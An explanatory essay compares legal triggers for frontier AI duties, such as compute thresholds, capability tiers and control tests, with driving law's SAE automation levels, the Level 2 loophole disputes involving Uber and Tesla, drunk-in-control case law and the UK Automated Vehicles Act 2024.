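# Should AI obligations attach to capability tiers or to whoever controls the system?

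## How a law decides when AI duties begin and who bears them

Since 2023, governments have begun to write laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since enacted laws too. The drafters of each law had to decide when its duties begin and who must carry them out. Broadly, they can attach the duties to a technical measure of the system, such as how much computation was used to build it or how it performs in tests, or to whoever directs the system and can change and stop it.

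### Whether, who and what

A law on AI has to set three separate things: the trigger, the duty-holder and the duties themselves. The trigger is the condition that, once met, brings the law's duties into force. The duty-holder is the person or company that must carry them out. The duties might include publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident within fifteen days.

Legislators largely agree on what developers must do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and lists four duties common to all of them: write a safety plan, publish it, assess the model's risks and take steps to reduce them. The nine differ on which models and which firms they cover. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have put duties on model developers, operators of the computing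 clusters used for training, and outside auditors. The state's later SB 53 puts duties only on developers.

A legislature can make AI duties begin at a fixed amount of computing or at a capability tier, which is a band defined by what a system can do. It can also use a grade on an engineering classification, a scale that engineers wrote to describe systems, such as the SAE levels that sort driving automation from 0 to 5. Another option is a company-level trigger such as annual revenue. Drafters mostly use a control test, based on who in fact directs a system, can change it or can stop it, to identify who bears the duties, but they can also use one as a trigger.

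### Proxies, rules and standards

Most triggers are proxies, meaning that the law uses something easy to measure in place of the thing its drafters worry about. Speed limits, for example, are meant to prevent dangerous driving, which depends on the road, the weather, the traffic and the state of the brakes. A police officer can't measure all of that with an instrument but can measure speed, so the statute sets a speed limit.

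A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is over-inclusive because it covers drivers its drafters did not mean it to, such as someone doing 60 at dawn on a dry, straight, empty road, who endangers nobody. It is also under-inclusive because it does not cover someone doing 50 on ice in fog, who may well kill someone. Changing the number only trades one error for the other. A limit of 65 would allow the dawn driver's speed, but it would also allow more dangerous driving.

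The New York Vehicle and Traffic Law's *Basic rule and maximum limits* (2025) prohibits driving faster than is "reasonable and prudent" in the conditions and, with some exceptions, driving above 55 mph. The 55 mph limit is a rule, the same for everyone and known beforehand, while "reasonable and prudent" is a standard that an officer or a court applies to the particular drive.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set. Lawmakers set a rule's content before people act, while courts set a standard's content afterwards. A rule therefore usually takes more work to write. A standard is harder to follow because people have to guess what a court will later decide, and they are more likely to do what the law requires if they can easily find out what that is. Kaplow treated the level of detail as a separate question. A rule can set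 a different speed limit for every road and hour, and the added detail can reduce both kinds of error as long as drivers can keep track of it.

Montana's speed statute set no numerical limit and instead required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper", given factors such as traffic, brakes, the vehicle's weight and the road surface. On a Sunday morning in March 1996, a patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko's new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 on a dry, nearly empty highway and ticketed him. Two juries convicted him. On appeal, the judges pressed the state's attorney general to name a speed that would have been lawful, and the attorney general could not. Asked whether a driver just didn't know, the attorney general replied, "You don't know, but you have a lot of good guidance". About 190 officers were on the road, each applying their own judgment.

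In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court struck the provision down as too vague, partly because nothing in it showed how to weigh the listed factors against each other. The court left the laws against reckless and careless driving in place. By the next year Montana again had a numerical speed limit, 75 miles per hour on interstate highways, according to Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on montanabahn*. The ruling does not carry straight over to AI, because Stanko faced a criminal charge and American courts generally accept looser wording in business regulation that carries only civil fines. Still, a company about to spend heavily on a model would want a better answer than the attorney general gave.

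Drafters can combine a precise trigger with broad duties in one law. The EU AI Act uses a number for its trigger, but CSIS notes that its four main duties for the largest models are broadly worded, with the detail left to a voluntary code. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends that regulation of frontier AI start with high-level principles about what developers must do, because the risks are poorly understood, and move towards specific rules as regulators learn. This advice concerns the content of the duties and does not settle how to write the trigger.

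### What training compute is

The technical measure legislators have used most is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training starts with more or less random values and adjusts them step by step until the model's output fits the training data. Each step takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications on numbers stored in floating-point form, which is similar to scientific notation. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The legal thresholds count total FLOP, whereas FLOPS usually means operations per second.

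A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips, sharing the work perfectly, would take about 116 days.

A compute threshold triggers duties at a fixed amount of training compute, such as the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP or the 10^26 in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Schuett and colleagues point out that compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves only a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues (2024) conclude from this in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that regulators can use compute to choose which models deserve a closer look, but should use capability and risk thresholds instead to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

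### From developer to user

Several organisations could bear the duties for a single AI product. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a healthcare app built on another organisation's large language model, and counts at least four participants behind the finished product. The developer trains the model, often on machines that belong to a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services or Google Cloud. A hosting company such as Hugging Face makes the model available to others. The app company then fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further on medical material so that its parameters change. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) calls anyone who modifies another developer's model in this way a "downstream developer". A clinic then uses the app, and a patient receives advice they had no part in producing.

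One firm often plays several of these parts. Microsoft, for example, runs a cloud, hosts models for others and supplies model services. The chain has also been getting longer. In 2026, after feedback from more than sixty companies, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority revised its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which gives guidance on AI agents (systems that plan and act over many steps towards a user's goal). The revision separated the providers of agent platforms from the firms that build systems and apps.

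*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain that nobody controls from end to end and in which each party knows only part of the risk. The developer knows the model's weak points but not what people will do with it. The downstream developer, often a smaller firm with less technical skill, adapts the model to the setting where harm occurs. The business that uses the system understands that setting best but may not know about the weak points. Some faults arise only when the parts are combined, so they stay hidden until somebody uses the complete system.

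The word "deployer" causes confusion because its meaning varies by source. In the EU AI Act, a deployer uses a system under its own authority, while a provider develops a system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market under its own name. For Reed and colleagues, the deployer is the firm in the middle that adapts the model. In AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), guidance from Singapore, it is the firm that offers the application to end users. So the clinic is a deployer under the EU AI Act and a user for Reed and colleagues.

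How a developer releases a model affects how much control it keeps. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off a customer or correct a fault for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, so the developer can't cut off users or correct faults in copies that others already hold.

### Four criteria for comparing legal tests

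Legal tests can differ in how stable they are over time, how hard they are to game, how easily people can tell in advance whether a test applies to them, and how well they place duties on those able to prevent harm.

A legal test is stable for as long as it picks out the cases its drafters had in mind. After a series of workshops on frontier AI regulation, Toner and Fist noted in 2023 that "frontier AI" can mean either the models at the cutting edge, which change as the field advances, or every model above some level of risk. The second group will come to include models far behind the state of the art. A statute with a fixed numerical threshold covers this growing group, whether or not its drafters intended that.

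Gaming a law means changing what it measures without reducing the danger. Toner and Fist gave an example from finance, where American institutions must report transactions above $10,000 and many people and businesses responded by splitting large transactions into smaller ones. They expected AI developers to become similarly creative about counting compute once heavy duties depended on the count. A test based on control can also be gamed, since a company can rewrite its contracts so that someone else appears to be in charge.

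Stanko's complaint was about certainty in advance, and in AI the timing of a duty matters as much as its wording. A developer can plan its training compute before the run starts, but Schuett and colleagues observe that capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training. It therefore makes little sense to impose a duty before training based on a capability that nobody can yet observe.

The ability to prevent harm matters more for deciding who bears a duty than for deciding when it begins. A duty achieves little if the person who bears it could not have prevented the harm. Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, whom Reed and colleagues cite on this point, argue that the responsible party needs knowledge and control at the same time. That requirement is hard to meet in a chain like the healthcare one.

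Any test is likely to have some weakness. A fixed number gives certainty, but that certainty also lets a company that wants to avoid the duties stay just under it. A standard is harder to evade because a court can look past the paperwork, but honest companies have to guess where the line is.

### The two positions

Supporters of capability tiers and compute thresholds argue that duties should depend on the model. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, it can do so whoever controls it, so regulators should examine it closely before it spreads. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the most suitable initial measure because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. A high threshold also spares small firms, since the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds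 of millions of dollars to train (Toner and Fist, 2023). With a compute threshold, regulators don't have to work out who controlled the system. Heim and Koessler concede that compute is an imperfect proxy and recommend it as a first filter, followed by tests of the model.

Some argue that obligations should fall on whoever controls the system. Reed and colleagues state the ordinary premise of regulation: "Those who have control can be held responsible for what they control." The AI Verify Foundation would allocate responsibility by each party's level of control, so that duties fall on the party able to act. It borrows the idea from cloud computing, where the provider and its customers each look after their own layer. On this view, a modest model used carelessly in a clinic may hurt more people than a powerful one used carefully, and a compute threshold would miss it. CCIA, a technology trade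 association, also argued from control when it objected in its *Comments on Singapore Proposed Model Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) that developers may have little control over users who abuse a well-designed system. This argument suits developers, though that doesn't make it wrong. A harder problem for control-based duties, which Reed and colleagues themselves raise, is that the user of an AI agent sets the goal but the system chooses the means, so the person nominally in control may be unable to foresee what it will do.

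Capability tiers and control tests mostly answer different questions, so a legislature could use the first to decide when duties begin and the second to decide who bears them. A regulator who knows a model's training compute has some basis for deciding whether duties should apply, but still needs a reason to put them on one firm rather than another. The American frontier laws mostly choose the developer. Knowing who controls a system helps identify the responsible firm, but is little help in deciding whether duties should apply, since harmless systems have controllers too. During training, the choice between assigning duties by compute and by control makes little difference, because the company using the compute can also stop the run. It matters much more after release. If a downstream developer alters an open-weight model, the compute total still identifies the original developer, who can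 no longer change or recall that copy. The firm that can change it may have used too little compute of its own to cross any threshold.

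## Automation levels in driving law

Several American states tied duties to an engineering classification, the SAE levels of driving automation, years before any legislature passed a frontier AI law. SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, first published the levels in January 2014 in document J3016, which it revised in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The levels run from 0 to 5 like capability tiers, but each one describes how a person and a machine share the driving, so the scale also resembles a control test.

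### How the levels divide the work

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the latest of those revisions, starts from the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. This includes steering, accelerating, braking, signalling, planning manoeuvres, and watching for and reacting to objects and events, but not choosing the destination or when to leave.

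When a system fails or reaches its limits, someone or something has to take over the driving or bring the car to a safe stop. SAE calls this the fallback. A system's operational design domain, another SAE term, is the set of conditions it is designed to work in. The domain might be slow motorway traffic or a single mapped city centre.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Fallback | Conditions |
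|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | One each | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Person, when needed | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could cope |

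Automatic emergency braking alone leaves a car at Level 0 because it acts only for a moment and the person does all the sustained driving. Cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead is Level 1. If the system also steers, it is Level 2. The driver must still watch the road throughout, because a Level 2 system recognises only some of the things it may need to react to.

At Level 3 the person may stop watching the road. A Level 3 traffic-jam feature does all the driving on a crowded motorway. When the traffic clears, it signals the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they respond. A Level 4 system does not need anyone to respond. If something breaks, it might pull onto the shoulder, switch on the hazard lights and call for help, and anyone inside is a passenger. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive, apart from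 conditions that a human driver could not handle either, such as a white-out snowstorm.

The biggest change comes between Levels 2 and 3, where the system takes over watching the road from the driver. SAE reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, and most laws that use the scale make their main legal distinction either there or between Levels 3 and 4.

An automation level applies to a feature, not to a whole car. One car might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway feature, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, so its level at any moment depends on which feature is on.

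SAE also warns that a higher level does not mean a better or more advanced system. Level 4 shuttles have run on enclosed tracks at airports for decades, and they are much easier to build than a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather. The levels do not account for most of what makes driving hard, so a law that imposes heavier duties at each higher level can burden the airport shuttle more than the car on the open road.

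### What the maker intended

A level records the role that the manufacturer intends the person to have. The manufacturer designs the feature around that role and explains it in the owner's manual. SAE states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and that no complete set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level.

Events on the road do not change a feature's level. If the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car falls asleep, the feature is still Level 3 and that person is still supposed to take over. A Level 5 feature that meets a road it can't handle is still Level 5. The same applies to prototypes. SAE considers it incorrect to classify a feature that its maker is designing for Level 4 as Level 2 just because a test driver has to supervise it.

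Automation levels are awkward to use as a legal trigger because, to check a level, a regulator has to find out what a company meant to build, and the company knows that best. By contrast, a regulator can, at least in principle, check a developer's count of training compute against records of the machines it used.

SAE describes its levels as "technical rather than legal" and says that J3016 imposes no requirements, so a feature that turns out to be Level 3 instead of Level 4 is not unsafe or in breach of anything for that reason alone. But SAE also lists answering questions of scope for people who write laws and regulations among the document's purposes. Legislators who used the levels to decide which vehicles a law covers were therefore using them for a purpose SAE had in mind, though they added legal consequences that SAE had not intended.

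SAE's engineers deliberately avoided the word "control" and instead listed who performs which part of the driving. They explain that "control", "actual physical control" and "ability to control" can have different meanings in law, which have little to do with control loops in engineering.

### How the levels entered American law

Other scales already existed when SAE published its own, J3016. SAE largely adopted the German Federal Highway Research Institute's scale and added Level 5. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had published its own scale in 2013. In September 2016 the US Department of Transportation switched to the SAE levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, this made J3016 the de facto global standard.

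The federal policy was guidance that companies were free to ignore. Federal law has few requirements specific to automated cars. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, a company can buy a mass-produced car that meets the ordinary federal safety standards, fit it with self-driving equipment and put it on the road, and no federal rule requires the car to pass a driving test. Any further conditions have to come from the states.

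Some states adopted SAE's concepts without naming J3016. In 2017, Texas defined an automated driving system as one that can perform the entire dynamic driving task and any necessary fallback without human intervention or supervision, which corresponds to Level 4 or 5. Other states cite J3016 directly. Nevada defines an autonomous vehicle as one designed to function at Level 3, 4 or 5. The New Mexico Administrative Code defines a fully autonomous vehicle by a system "designed to function as" Level 4 or 5, so the legal category depends on the design, as the SAE level does.

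By February 2020, the National Conference of State Legislatures had counted 29 states with enacted legislation on autonomous vehicles, including laws that only set up a study or a committee. In 2026 Carrier Atlas, a trucking trade site, reported that at least 26 states other than California had embraced testing. The two figures measure different things, and both are higher than the number of states with duties that depend on an SAE level.

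California's statute dates from 2012, before the SAE levels existed. Its test is whether the technology can drive the car without a human's active physical control or monitoring. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added the levels in 2018, when it wrote rules for cars with no driver inside. The version adopted in 2026, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, still requires an autonomous vehicle to be able to drive without a person's active control or monitoring and to meet the definition of Level 3, 4 or 5.

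A Level 2 feature needs no autonomous-vehicle permit. But before the public can use an ordinary-sized autonomous car, its manufacturer must drive 50,000 test miles under a state permit, describe its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe) and prove that it can pay damages. For heavy trucks, the mileage requirement is 500,000 miles with a test driver and another 500,000 without one.

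Within the regulated group, the DMV uses the levels more modestly, to decide what applicants must report, and the levels suit this purpose better. A manufacturer applying to deploy a Level 3 system reports the failures that made a test driver take over, while an applicant with a Level 4 or 5 system reports the times its vehicles became stuck. This makes sense because a Level 3 system relies on a person to take over, and a driverless car has nobody on board to do so.

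Revisions to a private standard can also affect laws that cite it. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) describes that year's changes, including a clearer boundary between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for people who help a vehicle remotely. Before then, SAE had classified vehicles designed to run without a driver on board only as Level 4 or 5. Since 2021 such a vehicle can also be Level 3 if a remote person stands ready to take over. The California rules adopt the April 2021 edition "as may be revised", which on its face would let an engineering committee change the state's legal boundary by publishing a new edition.

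### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA used the levels differently in June 2021, when it ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes that happened while driving automation was on or within 30 seconds of its use. Companies had to report practically any crash that caused injury or property damage at Levels 3 to 5, but only more serious crashes at Level 2, such as those involving a death, a hospital trip, an airbag deployment, a pedestrian or cyclist, or a vehicle that needed a tow.

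The difference has a practical reason. Most cars at Levels 3 to 5 belonged to company fleets, whose operators learn of every crash, however minor. Level 2 features are in millions of private cars, and the maker may learn of a crash only if the car transmits data or the owner complains. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 widened the gap by ending the reporting requirement for Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed.

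In the first ten months or so, companies reported 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems (273 of them in Teslas) and 130 involving Levels 3 to 5. These figures can't show which systems are safer. Tesla's cars send back more data than most, and Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, points out that the reports omit miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them.

The order is a useful model for designing triggers because it put duties on systems both at Level 2 and above it. A company that calls its system Level 2 still has to report crashes, though fewer of them. In California, the same label removes the permit, test-mile and safety-case requirements, so a company has much more to gain from using it.

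### The Level 2 loophole

Uber was the first company to publicly dispute whether its cars counted as autonomous. On 14 December 2016 it began carrying passengers in San Francisco in Volvos that drove themselves with an Uber employee behind the wheel. It had no testing permit, although a permit cost $150 and twenty other companies had one. The DMV told Uber the same day to stop and apply for one. Uber replied that the law covered only cars that could drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring them. It argued that its own cars needed constant monitoring, so they were no more autonomous than a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system.

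Uber's reading fitted the words of the statute, but under it the testing rules would not have applied to any car in the state. Those rules then required every permit-holder to keep a test driver at the wheel, and Uber's reading exempted any car with a supervisor. A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars. Uber moved its programme to Arizona and took out a California permit in March 2017. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The DMV settled the point in its 2018 rules, under which having an employee on board to monitor a car does not affect whether it counts as an autonomous test vehicle. SAE takes the same view of prototypes.

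Tesla's case was harder. In late 2020 the company began sending some customers software that could steer, turn and stop on city streets, as part of a package it sold as "Full Self-Driving". The DMV asked whether this was an autonomous vehicle. Tesla's lawyers answered that the feature was Level 2 and would remain so on general release. They listed things it might not recognise or react to, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones, and said the driver therefore had to supervise it at all times. Meanwhile, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was publicly predicting full autonomy. According to a DMV record of a March 2021 call, Tesla's head of Autopilot software said Musk's statements did not match the engineering reality.

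The DMV accepted the Level 2 description. In January 2022 it told a state senator that it was reconsidering, citing videos of dangerous driving, federal investigations and the views of outside experts, but it did not require Tesla to get a permit at that time. California defines deployment as operation on public roads by people who don't work for the manufacturer. If the DMV had classified the feature as Level 3 or above, every customer using it would therefore have been driving a vehicle that needed a deployment permit, which Tesla did not have.

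Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, call this the "Level 2 loophole". In *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021), a post on his Safe Autonomy blog, Koopman argued that companies were gaming the rules. They urged regulators to base safety law on J3016, which is explicitly not a safety standard, and they put autonomous test vehicles on public roads under a Level 2 label to escape oversight. On this view, Tesla's customers were doing the work of test drivers without the training.

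J3016 strongly supports this argument in one respect, because it assigns a prototype the level its maker is aiming for. If Tesla was aiming for a car that drives itself, its early versions were Level 4 prototypes, regardless of who sat at the wheel. Tesla could answer that SAE assigns levels to features, that the manufacturer decides what a feature is for, and that the feature it was sending to customers was for supervised driving. Any later driverless product would then be a separate feature. Both readings fit the text. They differ on whether "design intent" means the intent behind this release or behind the whole programme, and J3016 does not specify how to divide a product that changes every few weeks by software update.

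A company in this position benefits from giving different impressions to different audiences. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman describes a strong incentive for manufacturers to blur the difference between Level 2 and Level 4, and says the confusion is dangerous because a driver who believes the car can manage alone will stop paying attention. In December 2025 the California DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled consumers about its driver-assistance features. The decision addressed Tesla's marketing and left the features' Level 2 classification unchanged.

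### What the levels do well

The loophole is serious, but the states would have had trouble writing these laws without a common scale. Before 2014, an American manufacturer could find NHTSA's levels in one document and the German institute's categories in another. People also disagreed about the word "autonomous", which some used only for cars that drive themselves everywhere and others used for anything with automated steering. In slides prepared for NHTSA, SAE International said that levels provide a common framework for design, customer education and regulation, and make the driver's role clear at each stage.

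States that use the same automation levels can still write different laws. California draws its line below Level 3, while New Mexico's "fully autonomous" category begins at Level 4. Because the levels are shared, a manufacturer can see this difference at once, which it could not do if each state had invented its own terms. Companies evidently value the shared vocabulary. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) records that, when the state was drafting its 2026 rules, the industry objected that the proposed definitions of remote drivers and remote assistants did not match industry standards, and the DMV rewrote both to follow J3016.

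The levels also let a manufacturer know years before launch whether it will need a permit, because it chooses the person's role near the start of a design. Stanko, the Montana driver whose speeding conviction was overturned because the law set no numerical limit, had no such certainty. Unfortunately, letting the manufacturer choose the level also creates the loophole.

Part of the problem is which rules regulators tie to the levels. The levels specify who is supposed to be watching the road, which a regulator needs to know when writing rules on driver training, owner's manuals or which failures to report. They give little information about how likely the system is to make a mistake or whether a normal person could catch it in time, but a permit rule based on the levels uses them as a proxy for both.

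### Repairs to the scale

Koopman proposed one fix in Safe Autonomy's *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024). The industry already used "Level 2+" as a marketing term, although SAE forbids fractional and qualified levels. Koopman would define it in law as a Level 2 feature that can also change roads, by turning at an intersection or taking an exit at an interchange. A feature that can change lanes but not roads would remain Level 2. Legislators would then regulate Level 2+ together with Level 3.

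Koopman argues that drivers who hand over the steering lose concentration, and lose more of it as the automation improves, because hours pass without a mistake. They also have to guess what the car is about to do, and braking after it has lunged into a left turn across traffic is much harder than deciding whether to turn. He thinks it is unrealistic to ask an ordinary person to supervise a car for hours and then blame them for the crash. In his view, the car should be able to keep everyone safe for ten seconds, thirty seconds or longer while the person's attention returns, which is closer to what SAE expects of Level 3.

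This test is attractive because anyone can apply it. A regulator can see whether the car turns left without knowing what Tesla intends. The test would also be hard to evade, since a company would have to remove a function that customers are paying for. But turning at junctions is itself a proxy. A very reliable feature that works only on motorways may make its driver just as complacent, and Koopman thinks plain Level 2 has a complacency problem. He also concedes that someone would have to define "roadway" carefully.

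His more thorough alternative drops the numbers. In Safe Autonomy (2022), he argued that the time was right because the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association had apparently stopped supporting the levels. autoevolution's *AV Safety Expert Proposes a New Classification for Autonomy Levels* lists his four replacements as driver assistance, supervised automation, autonomous operation and vehicle testing. The testing category is meant to help close the loophole. A company trying out immature automation would fall into that category whatever level it claimed, and would have to follow SAE J3018, a separate SAE document on road-test safety, including the use of trained test drivers.

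A testing category still needs a way to tell a test from a finished product. Tesla called its city-driving software a "beta" for more than three years, then renamed it "Supervised" in 2024. If the category had depended on the company's description, Tesla might have been able to leave it just by changing the name.

Others would shorten the scale. Bryan Reimer of MIT told an SAE meeting that "there is no need for Level 3" because it mixes Levels 2 and 4 and would only add to the confusion, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering reported. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane in slow traffic while the driver looks away, does not mention SAE levels, and Koopman credits it for that.

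California has kept the levels but changed how it applies them. California DMV's *Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2025), a draft of the new testing rules, extended the definition of an autonomous vehicle from one capable of operating at Levels 3 to 5 to one designed with that goal. This is close to what Koopman and Widen had asked for, because it can cover prototypes that still need supervision. According to the Final Statement of Reasons, the DMV may rely on manufacturer demonstrations, reports from other regulators and media sources to decide whether a vehicle is autonomous. A company's letter would then be only one piece of evidence, and a chief executive's public promises could be another.

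The rules took effect as part of a larger package. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes tougher permitting, reporting and enforcement, along with the state's first permits for automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters union announced a lawsuit over driverless heavy trucks, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026). The dispute is over whether to allow the trucks, not how to classify them.

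CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* describes the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, as a measure to speed up deployment by setting federal safety standards and strengthening NHTSA's authority. With national standards, fewer duties would depend on a state's reading of J3016. The standards would not by themselves decide who is responsible for the car's driving while the system is on. Some states and the United Kingdom have settled that question by naming the legal driver in a statute.

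## Driving law that asks who is driving

American courts had to decide who controls a car long before any car could drive itself, mostly in cases where a drunk person had fallen asleep in a parked car. Many states punish people for being in "actual physical control" of a vehicle while drunk, even if they aren't driving it, so that police can step in before they pull into traffic. Arizona's legislature did not define the phrase, and the state's judges spent decades working out what it covers.

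### Asleep in the front seat

One morning in September 1992, an officer found Victor Love asleep in his car in the emergency lane of Interstate 17, with the engine running, his head near the passenger door and his legs under the steering wheel. The officer called through the window, sounded the siren and shook him. When Love sat up, he reached straight for the gearshift. At the time, Arizona's lower courts held that a drunk person in a car was in control of it unless the car was completely off the roadway and the ignition was off. Love's engine was on, so the trial court convicted him.

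The rule was easy to apply, but it had already produced an odd result. A man left a party in February, walked to his car in a private parking lot, started the engine for the heater, and fell asleep. Nobody disputed that he had not driven and did not mean to, yet an appeal court reinstated his conviction because the key was on. Meanwhile, a drunk driver at the roadside could stop being "in control" by switching off the ignition as the police car approached. The ignition was a proxy for danger, and like a speed limit, the rule covered some people who posed no danger and missed some who did.

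In *State v. Love* (Zlaket, 1995), the state's supreme court abandoned the rule and ordered a new trial. It said a jury should weigh all the circumstances, including where the key was, whether the person was awake, where the car had stopped, the weather and whether the heater was on. The jury should then decide whether the person was using the car as a "stationary shelter" or posed a threat through "present or imminent control". Two judges dissented because they thought the old rule already covered everything that mattered, since a person in a running car is one step from driving whether or not the air conditioner is on.

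The flexible test has made results harder to predict. An Illinois court found that a man asleep on the back seat of a locked car with the keys in the ignition was in control of it (*People v. Davis*, Lexplug). He had argued that someone inside a zipped sleeping bag plainly had no intention of driving (opinion on case.law). An Oklahoma court reached the opposite result for someone asleep in the cargo area with the keys in the ignition to power the radio (*State ex rel. Department of Public Safety v. Kelley*, Lexplug). Wyoming's supreme court took the broadest view of control, holding that a person able to start the car and drive away has about as much control as someone driving it (passage in the Nevada case *Bullock v. Dept. of Motor Vehicles*, Justia).

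Arizona courts have since had to decide how remote the possibility of driving can be and still support a conviction. In the case that later reached the Arizona Supreme Court as *State v. Zaragoza*, the trial judge told the jury to consider the defendant's "potential use" of the vehicle. An appeal court reversed the conviction because it found that phrase misleading.

All these courts consider what the person could do next as well as what they are doing. Someone reading a newspaper in the driver's seat of a self-driving car could take the wheel at any moment, so the drunk-driving test could make that person the driver even while the automation is supposed to relieve them of driving.

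### Statutes that name an operator

Several states have dealt with this by naming the operator in advance. Under Florida's 2012 law, the operator was whoever "causes the vehicle's autonomous technology to engage", even from outside the car. Under a 2019 amendment, the automated driving system itself, while on, "shall be deemed to be the operator". Under Texas's 2017 law, the owner of the automated driving system "is considered the operator" for traffic law, whether or not the owner is in the vehicle.

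Florida's later wording relieves the passenger of responsibility, but software cannot pay a fine or appear in court. In Texas, police can send the ticket to the owner of the driving system. For a robotaxi fleet, that will usually be the company running it. For a family's own car, the owner is less obvious, because the buyer owns the computer under the seat and the manufacturer normally keeps the rights to the software.

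*Legal Landscape*, a 2018 review of state laws for the National Cooperative Highway Research Program, describes two other approaches. A failed 2017 Arizona bill would have declared that a person is not operating a car while artificial intelligence software is lawfully driving it, but the bill named no one else as the operator. A 2016 draft of California's rules made the manufacturer responsible for safe operation, including obeying traffic law, if its car did not rely on a driver to step in. That duty applied only in the conditions the manufacturer had designed the car for.

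### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

The British Parliament passed a much fuller scheme in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The Act followed three rounds of consultation and a joint report, published in January 2022, by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform.

The scheme starts with a two-part "self-driving test". The maker must have designed or adapted the vehicle with the intention that some feature will let it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be capable of doing so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The first part of the test depends on intention, as an SAE level does, but the second is a capability test that the government applies. The Secretary of State, the responsible minister, judges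 each vehicle for particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass for motorways and fail for town centres. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles, approved by Parliament, is in force. Those principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

Every authorised vehicle must at all times have an "authorised self-driving entity", named in a public register. This company has general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the test, and it must be reputable, financially sound and competent. The Law Commissions left open whether it would be the carmaker, the software developer or a partnership of the two, provided it was closely involved in assessing safety and could pay for a recall. They had first named the role after the driving system alone. Consultees objected that nobody can separate the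 safety of the software from that of the car, so the Commissions changed the name and made the company responsible for the whole vehicle.

If an authorised car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the minister may suspend or withdraw its authorisation without the company's agreement. The Law Commissions wanted regulators to handle such cases with warnings, orders and civil penalties, reasoning that companies would share what went wrong more readily if not every violation led to prosecution. They also proposed new offences for companies that mislead regulators or conceal safety information.

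Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", someone who is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it. The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives, such as speeding. The law otherwise still treats that person as the driver, responsible for things like unpaid tolls and bad parking. The immunity also does not cover the driver's "condition or qualifications", so a drunk user-in-charge can still be guilty of a drink-driving offence. British law matches the Arizona judges' view on this point, since a person who may have to take the wheel must be fit to do so.

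Some features need nobody in the driving seat. For these journeys, the Act lets the government license operators, which would be generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems on the way. The same company may be both the authorised entity and the operator. The Law Commissions did not expect an operator's staff to watch every car. They considered that a person who steers or brakes a car through a screen is driving it remotely, so a car that needs this is not self-driving.

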